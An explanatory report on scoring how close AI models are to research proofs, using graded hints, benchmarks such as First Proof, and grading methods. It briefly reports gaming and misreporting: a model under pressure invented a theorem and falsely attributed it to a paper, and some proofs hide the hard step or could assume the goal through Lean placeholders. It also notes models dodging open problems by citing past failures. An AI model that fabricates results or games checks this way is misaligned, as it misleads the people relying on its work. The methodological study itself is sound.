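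Tu and colleagues used the solutions to the first two questions of each exam problem as training hints, most of them in a version written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They also changed the reward so that a wrong final proof scored 0 and a correct one scored between 0.7 and 1, depending on o3-mini's rating of the reasoning. They trained on 105 problems and tested on the other 46.

The table gives both studies' scores without hints. The first three rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last three are scores on the exam problems.

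| Study | Model | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Tu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.1% | 11.7% | 19.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 19.6% | 34.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 25.2% | 32.9% | 47.8% |

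In the first study, ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement, and hints added only one or two points. Hints also made the Qwen2.5 model take 2.3 times as long to train. The second study found much larger effects, but it used only 46 test problems, so the 15-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct amounts to seven problems. Tu and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for a gain of this size at 4 to 26 points.

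The control for the content of the hints shows convincingly that having more text in the prompt doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Training the models with hints from other problems gave almost the same scores as training them without hints. Relevant hints gave about half of the full gain when they were in reverse order and had no labels.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by imitation instead of rewards. It imitates reasoning that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, writes with hints from a tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger model works through a contest problem, and the tutor compares its solution with a reference. If the solution is wrong, the tutor deletes everything after the last useful paragraph and adds a hint, and the larger model continues from there. The weakest hint names the next goal, and the strongest carries out a single step.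 The hints get stronger when the larger model stalls and weaker when it makes progress. In the finished text, the hints read like the larger model's own thoughts.

After training on the edited text, the small model solved 64.4% of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 without a tutor, compared with 60.6% after imitating the larger model's unedited reasoning. On 45 olympiad proofs, its average mark rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. The number of attempts with at least 6 marks rose from 20 to 41 out of 1,440, but the number of problems with such an attempt rose only from five to six. So the training mostly made the model more reliable on proofs it could already sometimes produce. When the researchers also removed examples with excessive hints from the training data, the model earned at least 6 marks on eight problems.

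### Whether a hinted success puts a problem within reach of training

A model cannot learn from a problem it never solves in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a hint that produces some successes makes the problem usable. Liao and colleagues tested this with about 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved in an earlier training run. Training on these problems without hints raised the model's average on the six benchmarks only from 53.3% to 54.1%. With medium hints and a longer run, the average reached 58.3%. The model therefore learned something from problems it could previously solve only with help.

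But the benchmarks contain other problems, so the gain doesn't show that the model could now solve the 4,500 by itself. Another run provides some evidence about the training problems, because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed hints on fewer of them as training went on. It saw each problem about four times, though, and may partly have remembered the answers. A better test would be to train a model on half of a set of problems it solves only with hints, then measure how many of the other half it solves without them.

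The available comparison found no sign that problems needing only a weak hint are easier to learn from. If they are, a model's distance from a solution would help predict how much training it still needs. After equally long training on the hard problems, the model averaged 56.7% with weak hints, 56.4% with medium ones and 57.1% with detailed ones. Weak hints may teach more per success but produce fewer successes, so the two effects could cancel out.

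Some problems remain unsolved even with hints. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to solve 30% of its training problems at any hint level, compared with 40% in ordinary training. The method has no correct solutions to reinforce on these problems. The stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on only about 1% with either method, so the share of unsolved problems depends heavily on the model.

All three training methods also start from a written solution, which an open problem doesn't have. Once a proof is published, a company could use hints from it to train an older model, but the model might learn only that proof. To make the model better at finding such proofs, the company would need many research problems with solutions, and the model would have to apply what it learned from them to a new problem. A model that reproduces the unit distance proof after a hint about number fields could learn from that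 problem, but experiments with contest problems can't show whether it would then find the next proof of that kind unaided.

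## Running the attempts and marking the proofs

A tester can attribute a change in the success rate to a hint only if the attempts at every level are otherwise alike and are marked to the same standard. Both conditions are harder to meet with research proofs than with school problems, because one attempt can take a day and an expert may need hours to mark it.

### Attempts, budgets and tools

The word "attempt" needs a definition, because a single run of a system can include many proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad problems that writes 128 proofs in its first round, checks each distinct proof 64 times and refines the best ones in up to seven more rounds of 128, so one run can produce more than a thousand proofs. A difference between its success rate and that of a model that answers once would mostly reflect how much computing each used.

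The price of each attempt limits how many a tester can make at each hint level. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists what several AI systems cost on ten research problems in June. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem. ProofCouncil, which mainly uses the same model but also uses others, cost about $350. At those prices, twenty attempts at each of six hint levels would cost about $1,400 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and more than $40,000 with ProofCouncil.

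The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance. If a model's true success rate is 10% and the tester stops at the first success, dividing that one success by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 26% on average.

The spending limit on each attempt also affects the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra four times on one of Erdős's conjectures, outside their benchmark's fixed protocol. It proved the conjecture every time, at costs of $154, $194, $247 and $249. A limit of $200 would have cut off two of these attempts, unless the model had worked faster under a tighter limit. Astra's proofs of two other conjectures cost $363 and $617, more than the benchmark's normal limit of $300. A tester who records the cost of every success can estimate afterwards what the success rate would have been with a smaller budget, but not with a larger one.

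A limit in dollars is easy to set but depends on what companies charge. A limit in tokens does not depend on prices, but a token from a larger model takes more computing, so it is best to record both. Every model should have the same access to code, Lean and an offline library, because otherwise a hint may only make up for a missing tool.

### Fresh conversations or one long one

A tester can start a fresh conversation for each attempt or continue the same one, adding the next hint after each failure. Continuing is cheaper and is how a teacher would help a student. But a model that reaches level 3 this way has already used three attempts' budgets and may have proved useful lemmas. It may also keep pursuing a failed approach, as the model in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiment often did when it returned to its own ideas after a hint. And it can infer from each new hint that its last answer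 was wrong, information a model starting at level 3 would not have.

Some of these effects help the model and others hinder it, so a long conversation could make it look closer to a solution or further from one. People who want a proof rather than a measurement deliberately keep earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a system that stores accepted claims, dead ends and counterexamples so that later sessions can build on them.

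Fresh conversations are better for measurement because the attempts are independent and each level gets the same budget. The tester has to switch off any feature that lets a model remember earlier chats. One long conversation is still useful as a cheap pilot to find roughly where the model starts to succeed before the tester pays for full batches.

### Encouragement and the cycle double cover prompt

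The cycle double cover conjecture is that in every network without a bridge, one can choose loops that together use each link exactly twice. A bridge is a link whose removal would split off part of the network. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture in July 2026 after OpenAI told it not to give up.

OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* contains the full instructions. The model could run up to 64 agents at once, had to assign some of them to look for flaws in every candidate proof, and had to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, although 64 agents can do far more than eight hours of work in that time.

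Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the effort. The prompt also includes the line "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." This is both an existence hint and a direction hint, which puts the attempt at level 2. OpenAI gave this hint without knowing whether it was true, as Hoel had suggested in May.

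Telling the model that the conjecture was true probably helped little. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove it, so the model would have treated it as likely true anyway. Telling the model that a solution existed may have helped more, because mathematicians find that models often try to avoid working on an open problem by citing earlier failed attempts.

A tester could separate these effects by running four versions of the prompt, with and without the assumption and with and without the encouragement. In an ordinary series of hints, the encouragement has to be the same at every level, including level 0. Otherwise a model that stops after ten minutes unaided, but works for eight hours once it has the direction hint, will seem to have needed the hint. The encouragement also has to be worded neutrally, for example by asking for "a complete proof or disproof". OpenAI told the model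 to return only with "a complete affirmative proof", which gives away the direction.

Pressing a model harder may also produce more false proofs. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a prompt, supplied by OpenAI, that instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof. On a metric geometry problem that no system solved, it invented a theorem equivalent to the problem, attributed the theorem to an earlier paper, and deduced the result from it. ProofCouncil made some real progress on the same problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. This is only weak evidence, because the two systems differed in more than their prompts. Still, testers who push a model hard should plan for strict marking.

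### More attempts in place of a hint

A hint makes each attempt more likely to succeed, while extra attempts make it more likely that at least one does. In the earlier invented example, where a model lists five ideas and picks one at random, a hint identifying the right idea raised the success rate from 12% to 60%. Seven attempts without the hint have a 59% chance of producing at least one proof, about the same as one attempt with it.

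The amount of computing within an attempt can have a similar effect. When choosing problems for the June test, Abouzaid and colleagues had the problems' authors try them on several models for up to 30 minutes each, including GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting. None of these models solved any of the ten selected problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing for each answer, then solved five of them without a hint.

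Extra attempts don't help if the model never produces the right idea. But a model that rarely succeeds will probably succeed at least once in a large enough batch. Testers should therefore report the success rate per attempt, and leave how many attempts a hint is worth to the distance calculation.

### First Proof

The First Proof project has tested AI on research problems both with and without such controls. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten small theorems from their own unpublished work and gave anyone a week to prove them with AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that public models produced confident proofs of all ten in the organisers' trials, but only two were correct.

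OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the problems and at first thought that six of its proofs were probably correct, but later withdrew one. OpenAI explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model for clarifications after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Suggesting which strategy to retry is a hint, and picking the best attempt makes several attempts look like one. The model was also still in training and could solve two of the problems at the start but others only days later, so the successes came from several versions of it.

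The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI kept no clear record of the transcripts, so nobody can work out how much help each proof needed. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the models themselves. They accepted only systems that used public models, gave each one 24 hours and a single try at ten new problems, and allowed no human input. They then gave the solutions random animal names and passed them to 30 expert referees, two or three to a solution. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or to be rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a competent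 mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

A third round followed in October. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes much the same procedure, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work. The organisers also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would score higher by returning nothing than by returning a false proof. The table gives the June passes and some of the October results, which First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October.

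| Round | System | Main model | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | about $2,000 |

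Some of the June scores are uncertain. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of errors on OpenAI's side, and would plausibly have solved it. Momus also had technical faults. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil a score of six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five, because some answers were close to the pass mark.

The improvement from June to October is not a clean measure of progress, because the October problems were new and their human proofs could be up to 12 pages long instead of 8. A tester could get a better comparison by giving the October problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, first without hints and then with them. At least one system solved each problem, and the organisers have published the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports, which the tester could use to write the hints.

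### Referees, model graders and Lean

Expert referees can follow an unfamiliar argument, tell a slip from a fatal gap, and catch errors that others would miss. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about a random heat equation failed because it quoted a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding. But experts also disagree. They debated whether to reject one ProofCouncil solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that was probably true but unproved.

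The greater difficulty is the amount of work that marking takes. In *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz reports that Mohammed Abouzaid considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings. Thirty experts took two days to check 39 solutions. Twenty attempts at each of six hint levels would give markers 120 proofs of a single theorem, all with similar ideas and many with well-hidden gaps.

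Models can mark that many proofs cheaply, but they make more mistakes. In a check reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated how serious the errors were in two groups of proofs. One group came from withdrawn papers in which reviewers had found a flaw, and the other contained proofs that reviewers had described as correct. Given one proof from each group, the model rated the flawed one as worse 81% of the time, while guessing would get 50%.

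Such errors matter most where successes are rare. Suppose that 2 of 100 attempts are correct, and a model grader passes both along with 5% of the wrong ones. It will pass about seven proofs, five of them wrong, and the success rate will look more than three times as high as it is. Careless marking would therefore inflate the success rates of weak models with few hints the most.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* uses a stricter design for its experiments, with a jury of three models from different companies. If the first round of marking doesn't settle the score, each model marks the proof again after seeing the others' assessments, and the lowest mark counts. This removes many false passes, but not those caused by a mistake that all three models make.

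A system's own assessment of its work is weaker evidence still. Jiang and colleagues credit Ansatz with passing all ten June problems, including the one in metric geometry. Nine of the solutions are complete according to the system's own model verifier, and the tenth is partial. The researchers caution that these outcomes differ from expert validation and include continued searches, so the ten out of ten isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

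Lean avoids these errors. Every attempt in an assisted reproduction test can use the same formal statement, so a mathematician has to check only once that it matches the problem. OpenAI posted a Lean version of the cycle double cover proof on the same day as the proof, according to the references in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026). A tester could reuse the formal statement from that version after checking that it treats details such as parallel links as the prompt does. The tester should also search each proof for placeholders and extra axioms, which would let a model assume what it is supposed to prove.

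Lean also rejects correct arguments that the model couldn't formalise, so a sensible procedure is to accept whatever Lean accepts and have a model search the remaining attempts for complete written arguments. Experts would then mark those arguments and a random sample of the attempts the model dismissed. Publishing the human and model marks side by side, as *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) does for three models, lets readers count the disagreements.

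### Partial credit

A rejected proof may contain most of a solution or nothing at all. In June, the referees rejected both ProofCouncil's openly partial solution in metric geometry and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's circular one. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil's developers looked into the three problems nobody solved and found that the systems sometimes lacked one critical idea and sometimes had the right approach but couldn't carry out the details. A hint would probably help much more where only an idea was missing.

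In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki tried to measure such differences. He analysed eleven fresh attempts by one model at a problem he had written for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of an Epoch AI benchmark. The answer is a large whole number, and the official solution has seven steps. Only one attempt reached the answer. The table shows how many of the other ten found each step.

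| Step | Found fully | Found partly |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a lower-dimensional structure | 4 | 6 |
| Compute a key numerical invariant | 6 | 4 |
| Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 0 | 7 |
| Derive auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 |
| Express the count in terms of those objects | 0 | 5 |
| Determine which cases satisfy the constraints | 2 | 4 |
| Use a symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 0 | 1 |

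Together, the failed attempts fully covered four of the steps and partly covered the other three. Naskręcki considers the final symmetry the bottleneck, and the model found that step least often. But a hint about the symmetry alone might not have been enough, because only the successful attempt fully recognised the special class or found the counting formula. A tester could find out by supplying one missing step at a time in new attempts.

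The numerical scores are less reliable than the table. Naskręcki awards one point for a step found fully and half a point for one found partly, and reports an average of 2.2 out of 7 for the ten failures. By that rule, the entries in the table average 2.9, and each attempt scores half a point or a full point more than published. Partial credit requires many small judgements, so at least two people should mark each attempt independently.

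A nearly correct answer is also a poor sign that an attempt is close to a solution. Three attempts extrapolated from small cases and came within 7% of the correct number, but their published scores were only 0.5 or 1 out of 7. The attempt that scored 4.5 was much closer to a solution, even though its answer was less accurate.

A list of steps also favours attempts that follow the official solution, since an equally good but different route earns few points. Partial credit is therefore better for deciding which hints to write than for ranking models. Another possible measure is repair time. One of First Proof's referees estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a ProofCouncil solution. Repair time doesn't depend on the route, although experts' estimates will vary.

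### Different proofs and restated hints

Any correct proof of the fixed statement should count as a success, whatever method it uses. In June, ProofCouncil solved the problem about the random heat equation with an argument that differed from the human one and gave a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, but a marker judging it by resemblance to the human solution would have counted it as a failure.

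This rule works only if the statement is precise. Another June problem was to find the probabilities p for which an inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The human authors proved it for all p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved it for every p of the form 1/k, and of the form 2/k with k at least 6, and found counterexamples for larger p. Neither set of values contains the other. The referees passed the solution, but a tester would have to specify beforehand which values a reproduction must cover.

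If a model ignores a level 4 hint and finds its own proof, the success counts at level 4. Moving it to level 2 would inflate the success rate there, because the failed level 4 attempts would not move with it. The tester should record the model's approach and run more attempts at level 2, since the model may not have needed the later hints.

A proof that only restates the hint should fail. The cycle double cover proof shows how easily this could happen. It starts from François Jaeger's theorem that each link of a bridgeless network can be given a non-zero string of three bits so that the strings at every node add up to zero. In *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, Geelen (2026) summarises the new part in one sentence, as using linear algebra to turn this assignment into a colouring. Each link gets two colours, and each colour appears on an even number of links at every node.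 The links of any one colour then split into loops, and since every link has two colours, the loops together use each link exactly twice.

That sentence would make a good level 5 hint. A test model could respond by stating Jaeger's theorem, claiming that the colouring exists "by linear algebra", and carefully explaining why the colouring gives the loops. Everything in this answer would be true, but the only hard step would be missing. The June referees often saw proofs like this, which gave the routine parts in meticulous detail and left the most difficult step to "standard arguments".

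The tester should list for each level what the hint supplies and what the model still has to prove. A model may use a hint as a suggestion, but it must prove any claim it takes from the hint unless the tester has said it can assume that claim. Markers need to see the hints to apply this rule, but knowing how much help an attempt had could influence their marks. The tester can avoid this by giving them all the hints without telling them which level each proof came from.

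## Calculating a distance from the results

After marking, the tester has a success rate for each hint level and wants a single number for how far the model is from the proof. Hoel wonders in The Intrinsic Perspective whether progress in AI is "just feather after feather being removed", which suggests counting the feathers, but proposes no way to do it. Others have proposed scores based on help, but none has yet published scores for a set of research proofs.

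### Published proposals

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) had a model split each reference solution into three hints that left out the answer, then tested other models with zero to three hints. For one set, they kept only school mathematics problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved less than 10% of the time. Scores on these problems rose from almost 0% without hints to about 80% with all three. The two models scored about the same with no hints and with all three, so one or two hints separated them best.

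van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the count with a continuous hint level H, which in one version is the share of a worked solution that the model sees. Leaving out their adjustments for the lowest and highest possible scores, their formula for a model's accuracy is

σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size or of the computing used to train it, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ are numbers fitted to the data. The ratio β₂/β₁ converts help into an equivalent increase in scale. If the ratio were 4, showing a model another quarter of the solution would help as much as training it with ten times the computing.

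The formula, fitted to the smaller models in a family, predicted the larger models' unaided scores with a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for predictions from unaided scores alone. This is the best evidence so far that models' scores with help contain information about their ability without it. But the questions had known answers, and each prediction was made within one family of models.

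The most developed proposal is Wen and colleagues' Priced Guidance, in which a model asks multiple-choice questions of a guide that knows the target idea. The model first gives each option a probability, and each answer then adds −log₂ p bits to its total, where p is the probability it gave the right option. In their illustration, the target is ResNet, a neural network design. The model gives computer vision a probability of 0.30 as the field, so learning that this is right adds 1.74 bits. After three answers, totaling 7.38 bits, it proposes the correct idea.

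They tested five models on the ideas behind 87 deep learning papers from May to September 2026. A judge model decided whether each proposal matched the paper's central object and mechanism. The table gives the costs of recovering 50% and 80% of the papers' ideas for the four models with published figures.

| Model | Bits for 50% of papers | Bits for 80% of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 104.3 |
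| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 141.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 111.0 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 102.4 | not reached |

The top three models are practically tied on the easier half of the papers, but Opus 5 needs more help than the other two on the harder ones. A benchmark that reported only medians would not show this difference.

In Alon and colleagues, Gowers proposes measuring a proof by the hints an expert would need, which rates proofs rather than models. He wants to use this measure to ask whether people can still find more complex proofs than AI can. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on the related problem of distinct distances would need a much longer series of hints than the unit distance counterexample. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured either proof this way.

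### Counting hints for students

Psychologists have scored people in this way since the early 1980s, when Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed graduated prompting. It is a form of dynamic assessment, in which the examiner helps the learner during the test and measures how much help the learner needs. A child tries to complete a pattern or a series of letters. After each failure, the examiner gives the next hint from a fixed list, which runs from general advice to nearly the full solution. The score is the number of hints the child needs before solving such puzzles alone. The examiner then counts hints again on new puzzles that combine or extend the same rules.

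In Campione and Brown's studies, these counts predicted how much children improved between a first and a second test, even after accounting for IQ and the first test's score. Hints on the new puzzles were the better predictor. The studies were small, though, and the later tests used the same kinds of puzzle. A 2008 review by Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs found that dynamic assessment in general predicted achievement about as well as ordinary tests. It predicted achievement better when every learner got the same help than when the examiner adapted the help to each learner's mistakes, which is a reason to fix the hints in advance.

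Tutoring software collects similar data automatically. A common assistance score adds up a student's wrong answers and requests for hints on a problem. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger studied ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor used in Massachusetts schools, and found that they could predict students' state test scores more accurately when they included measures of how much help the students needed. But students can click through the hints until the answer appears, so the score partly measures patience. A model can't do this when the tester decides which hints it gets.

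This evidence applies only partly to AI. Graduated prompting measures how quickly a child learns from help, while a model starts each attempt afresh and keeps nothing it learned in the previous one. The classroom studies show that the amount of help a child needs can be a meaningful score, but only tests on models can show whether the same is true for models and theorems.

### Three ways to score the help

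The hint threshold is the level at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. If the success rate is below half at level h and above half at the next level, linear interpolation gives

h + (0.5 − p_h)/(p_(h+1) − p_h),

where p_h is the success rate at level h.

The value of a hint in bits is log₂(p with hint / p without), where p is the model's success rate. A hint that doubles the success rate is worth one bit. A model needs 1/p attempts on average for its first success, so each bit also halves the expected number of attempts. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested a coding agent on 41 software tasks, giving it correct advice about which option to take at difficult points. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%, so the advice was worth log₂(39.0/14.6), or about 1.4 bits.

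The distance can be scored as the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that raises the success rate to at least half. This score doesn't depend on how a tester divided the hints into levels, but it does depend on the code that turns hints into bits. It is practically impossible to determine, because any hint that works gives only an upper limit, and ruling out a shorter one would require trying every shorter hint.

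Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, shows why bits are a natural unit here. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, it runs all possible programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If some program of length k bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, the search succeeds after roughly 2^k × t steps. Correctly revealing the program's first bit eliminates half of the candidates and halves the search time. Ten correct bits make the search about a thousand times faster, but any wrong bit eliminates the program that works.

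Gowers's score, 2^k + t, adds the finishing time t to the exponential term, while Levin multiplies the same two terms. Gowers concedes that the sum ignores the time it takes to explore the possible hints. Multiplying accounts for this, since an expert who tries all 2^k hints may have to spend up to t on each.

Language models first try ideas that seem promising, rather than going through programs in order of length. A hint therefore saves half the work only if it rules out ideas on which the model would have spent half its attempts. Priced Guidance accounts for this by using the model's own probabilities as the code. For GLM 5.3, encoding a paper's summary word for word takes a median of 1,147 bits, compared with 102 bits for guidance that leads the model to the same idea.

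The method also gives a lower limit on success without a guide. If the model picks its own answers at random, according to the probabilities it gave, it makes the guide's choices with probability 2^(−K), where K is their total in bits. Its success rate is at least this probability times its chance of then completing the proof. In an invented example for the unit distance problem, a model gives a probability of 1/4 to the conjecture being false, 1/8 to number fields being the right tool and 1/8 to letting their degree grow. These answers count as 2, 3 and 3 bits. If the model then completes the proof half the time, that adds one more bit, for a total of 9, so without the guide it would succeed in at least one attempt in 512. A tester would need well over a thousand unaided attempts to measure such a rate.

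This limit applies to a model that works through questions and picks answers at random, so an ordinary attempt may succeed more often or less often. The limit can also be far too low, because the guide follows one route to the proof and there may be many others.

### A worked example

The table gives invented results for two models on the unit distance problem, with 20 attempts at each of the six hint levels described earlier. The bits at each level are the value of moving up from the previous one.

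| Level | Model A: successes | Model A: bits gained | Model B: successes | Model B: bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 0 | unknown | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | unknown | 10 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.0 | 17 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.3 | 20 | 0 |

Model A succeeds in 40% of its attempts at level 3 and 80% at level 4, so its threshold is 3 + (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 3.25. Model B succeeds in exactly half of its attempts at level 2, so its threshold is 2. With 20 attempts per level, the 95% ranges are roughly 2.8 to 3.6 for A and 1.6 to 2.4 for B. The ranges don't overlap, so B is clearly closer to this proof.

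The hint at level 3 raises A's success rate from 5% to 40%. It is worth log₂(0.40/0.05) = 3 bits, and it cuts the expected number of attempts from 20 to 2.5. But the 5% comes from a single success, so a rough 95% range for the hint's value is about zero to six bits. A value in bits is therefore much less certain than a threshold when one of the two success rates is close to zero.

A's distance without hints is even harder to determine. A model with a true success rate r fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − r)^20, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 14%. Zero successes in 20 attempts are therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 14% (the one-sided 95% limit), even one in a million. The tester can conclude only that help raising A to certain success would be worth at least 2.8 bits. The same figure for B, based on its one unaided success, is 4.3 bits, so the unaided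 attempts alone don't show that A is further away.

Showing that A's unaided success rate is below 1% would take 299 attempts without a success, which would cost about $3,600 at ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June price. If A can reach the proof by asking a guide questions, Priced Guidance could supply the missing lower limit for much less.

### One scale for models and problems

A model's hint threshold on a theorem depends on both the model and the theorem. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, separates the two effects. It estimates an ability for each test taker and a difficulty for each problem on a shared scale, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains.

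In the simplest version, the chance that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is σ(θ − b), with the same S-shaped function σ as above. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73%, and an advantage of two units to 88%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this model to language models' answers, along with two extensions:

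- σ(a(θ − b)), where a measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones.
- c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where c is the chance of getting the problem right by guessing.

For proofs that Lean checks, c is practically zero.

To include hints, a tester can treat each theorem at each hint level as a separate problem with its own difficulty. A useful hint lowers the difficulty, and the hint threshold is the point at which the difficulty has fallen to the model's ability. The tester can then estimate the spacing between levels from the data instead of assuming that it is even.

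The worked example shows how this differs from counting bits. Under the simplest model, θ − b equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At level 2 this is −2.9 for A and 0 for B, so B is 2.9 units ahead. At level 3, B is 2.1 units ahead. The model requires the same lead at every level, but with 20 attempts per level, chance could easily explain the difference. The level 3 hint raises θ − b by 2.5 units for A and 1.7 for B, which are much closer than the 3.0 and 0.8 bits. The bits differ so much because B already succeeds half the time without the hint, so no hint can add more than one bit for B.

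Using such a model to extend A's trend from levels 2 to 4 back to level 0 gives an unaided success rate of about one in 1,400. This assumes that the existence and direction hints help A about as much as the later hints do, but A's results contain almost no evidence about that.

New models also don't need to attempt everything. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes how, once enough models have taken a test, a tester can hold the problems' parameters fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its own answers. The tester could therefore skip the hint levels at which the new model would almost certainly succeed or fail.

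Two models with similar overall performance can do well on different groups of questions, which a single ability number doesn't show. To account for this, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives every model and every question a position on a two-dimensional map. The closer the two are, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. A model that knows a lot of algebraic number theory could be near the unit distance proof and far from a proof in analysis that experts find equally hard.

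### How the scores can mislead

Hint levels have an order but no fixed spacing. A tester could split level 3 in two, first advising the model to generalise the best known construction and then naming number fields. If the advice alone doesn't help A, its threshold moves from 3.25 to 4.25, while B's stays at 2. The gap between the models grows by one level, although neither model has changed. Values in bits don't have this problem, because the bits for the two halves add up to the bits for the original step.

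Experiments confirm that the spacing depends on how one gives the hints. When van Adrichem and colleagues revealed a solution from the beginning, accuracy hardly rose until most of it was visible. When they revealed words chosen at random from the whole solution, accuracy climbed steadily. A model that needs half of the solution under one method may need much more or less under the other. Counting hints isn't reliable either. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), removing the hints from puzzles with one block of hints changed two models' scores by at most 4.8 percentage points. On puzzles with two or more blocks, removing them lowered the scores by 23.5 and 26.3 points.

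More help can also lower the success rate, so the rate may cross 50% more than once, leaving no single threshold. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model growing portions of a worked solution. On 68–75% of the problems, success didn't rise steadily, and a model that succeeded with one portion could fail with a larger one. Chance explains some of these reversals, but extra steps can also distract a model. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of AI research tasks, giving an agent the true solution lowered its scores on tasks such as filtering data, apparently because it tried to copy the solution exactly and made coding errors. Such a hint would have a negative value in bits.

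These reversals mostly disappear in averages. Zhou and colleagues found that average scores rose with every added hint, and van Adrichem and colleagues found smooth curves. An average threshold over many theorems is therefore much better defined than the threshold for any single theorem.

Averaging is no use if the ranking of the models changes with the amount of help. Without hints, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro on Zhou and colleagues' hardest problems, but it improved so slowly with hints that even Gemini 1.5 Flash eventually beat it by more than 30 percentage points. The simplest item response model doesn't allow for such changes in ranking, because it puts the more capable model ahead at every level of help. GPT-4o seems to have been better at solving problems than at using hints, and a hint threshold measures both abilities together. Changes in ranking were rare within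 the model families that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, so comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family are probably the most trustworthy.

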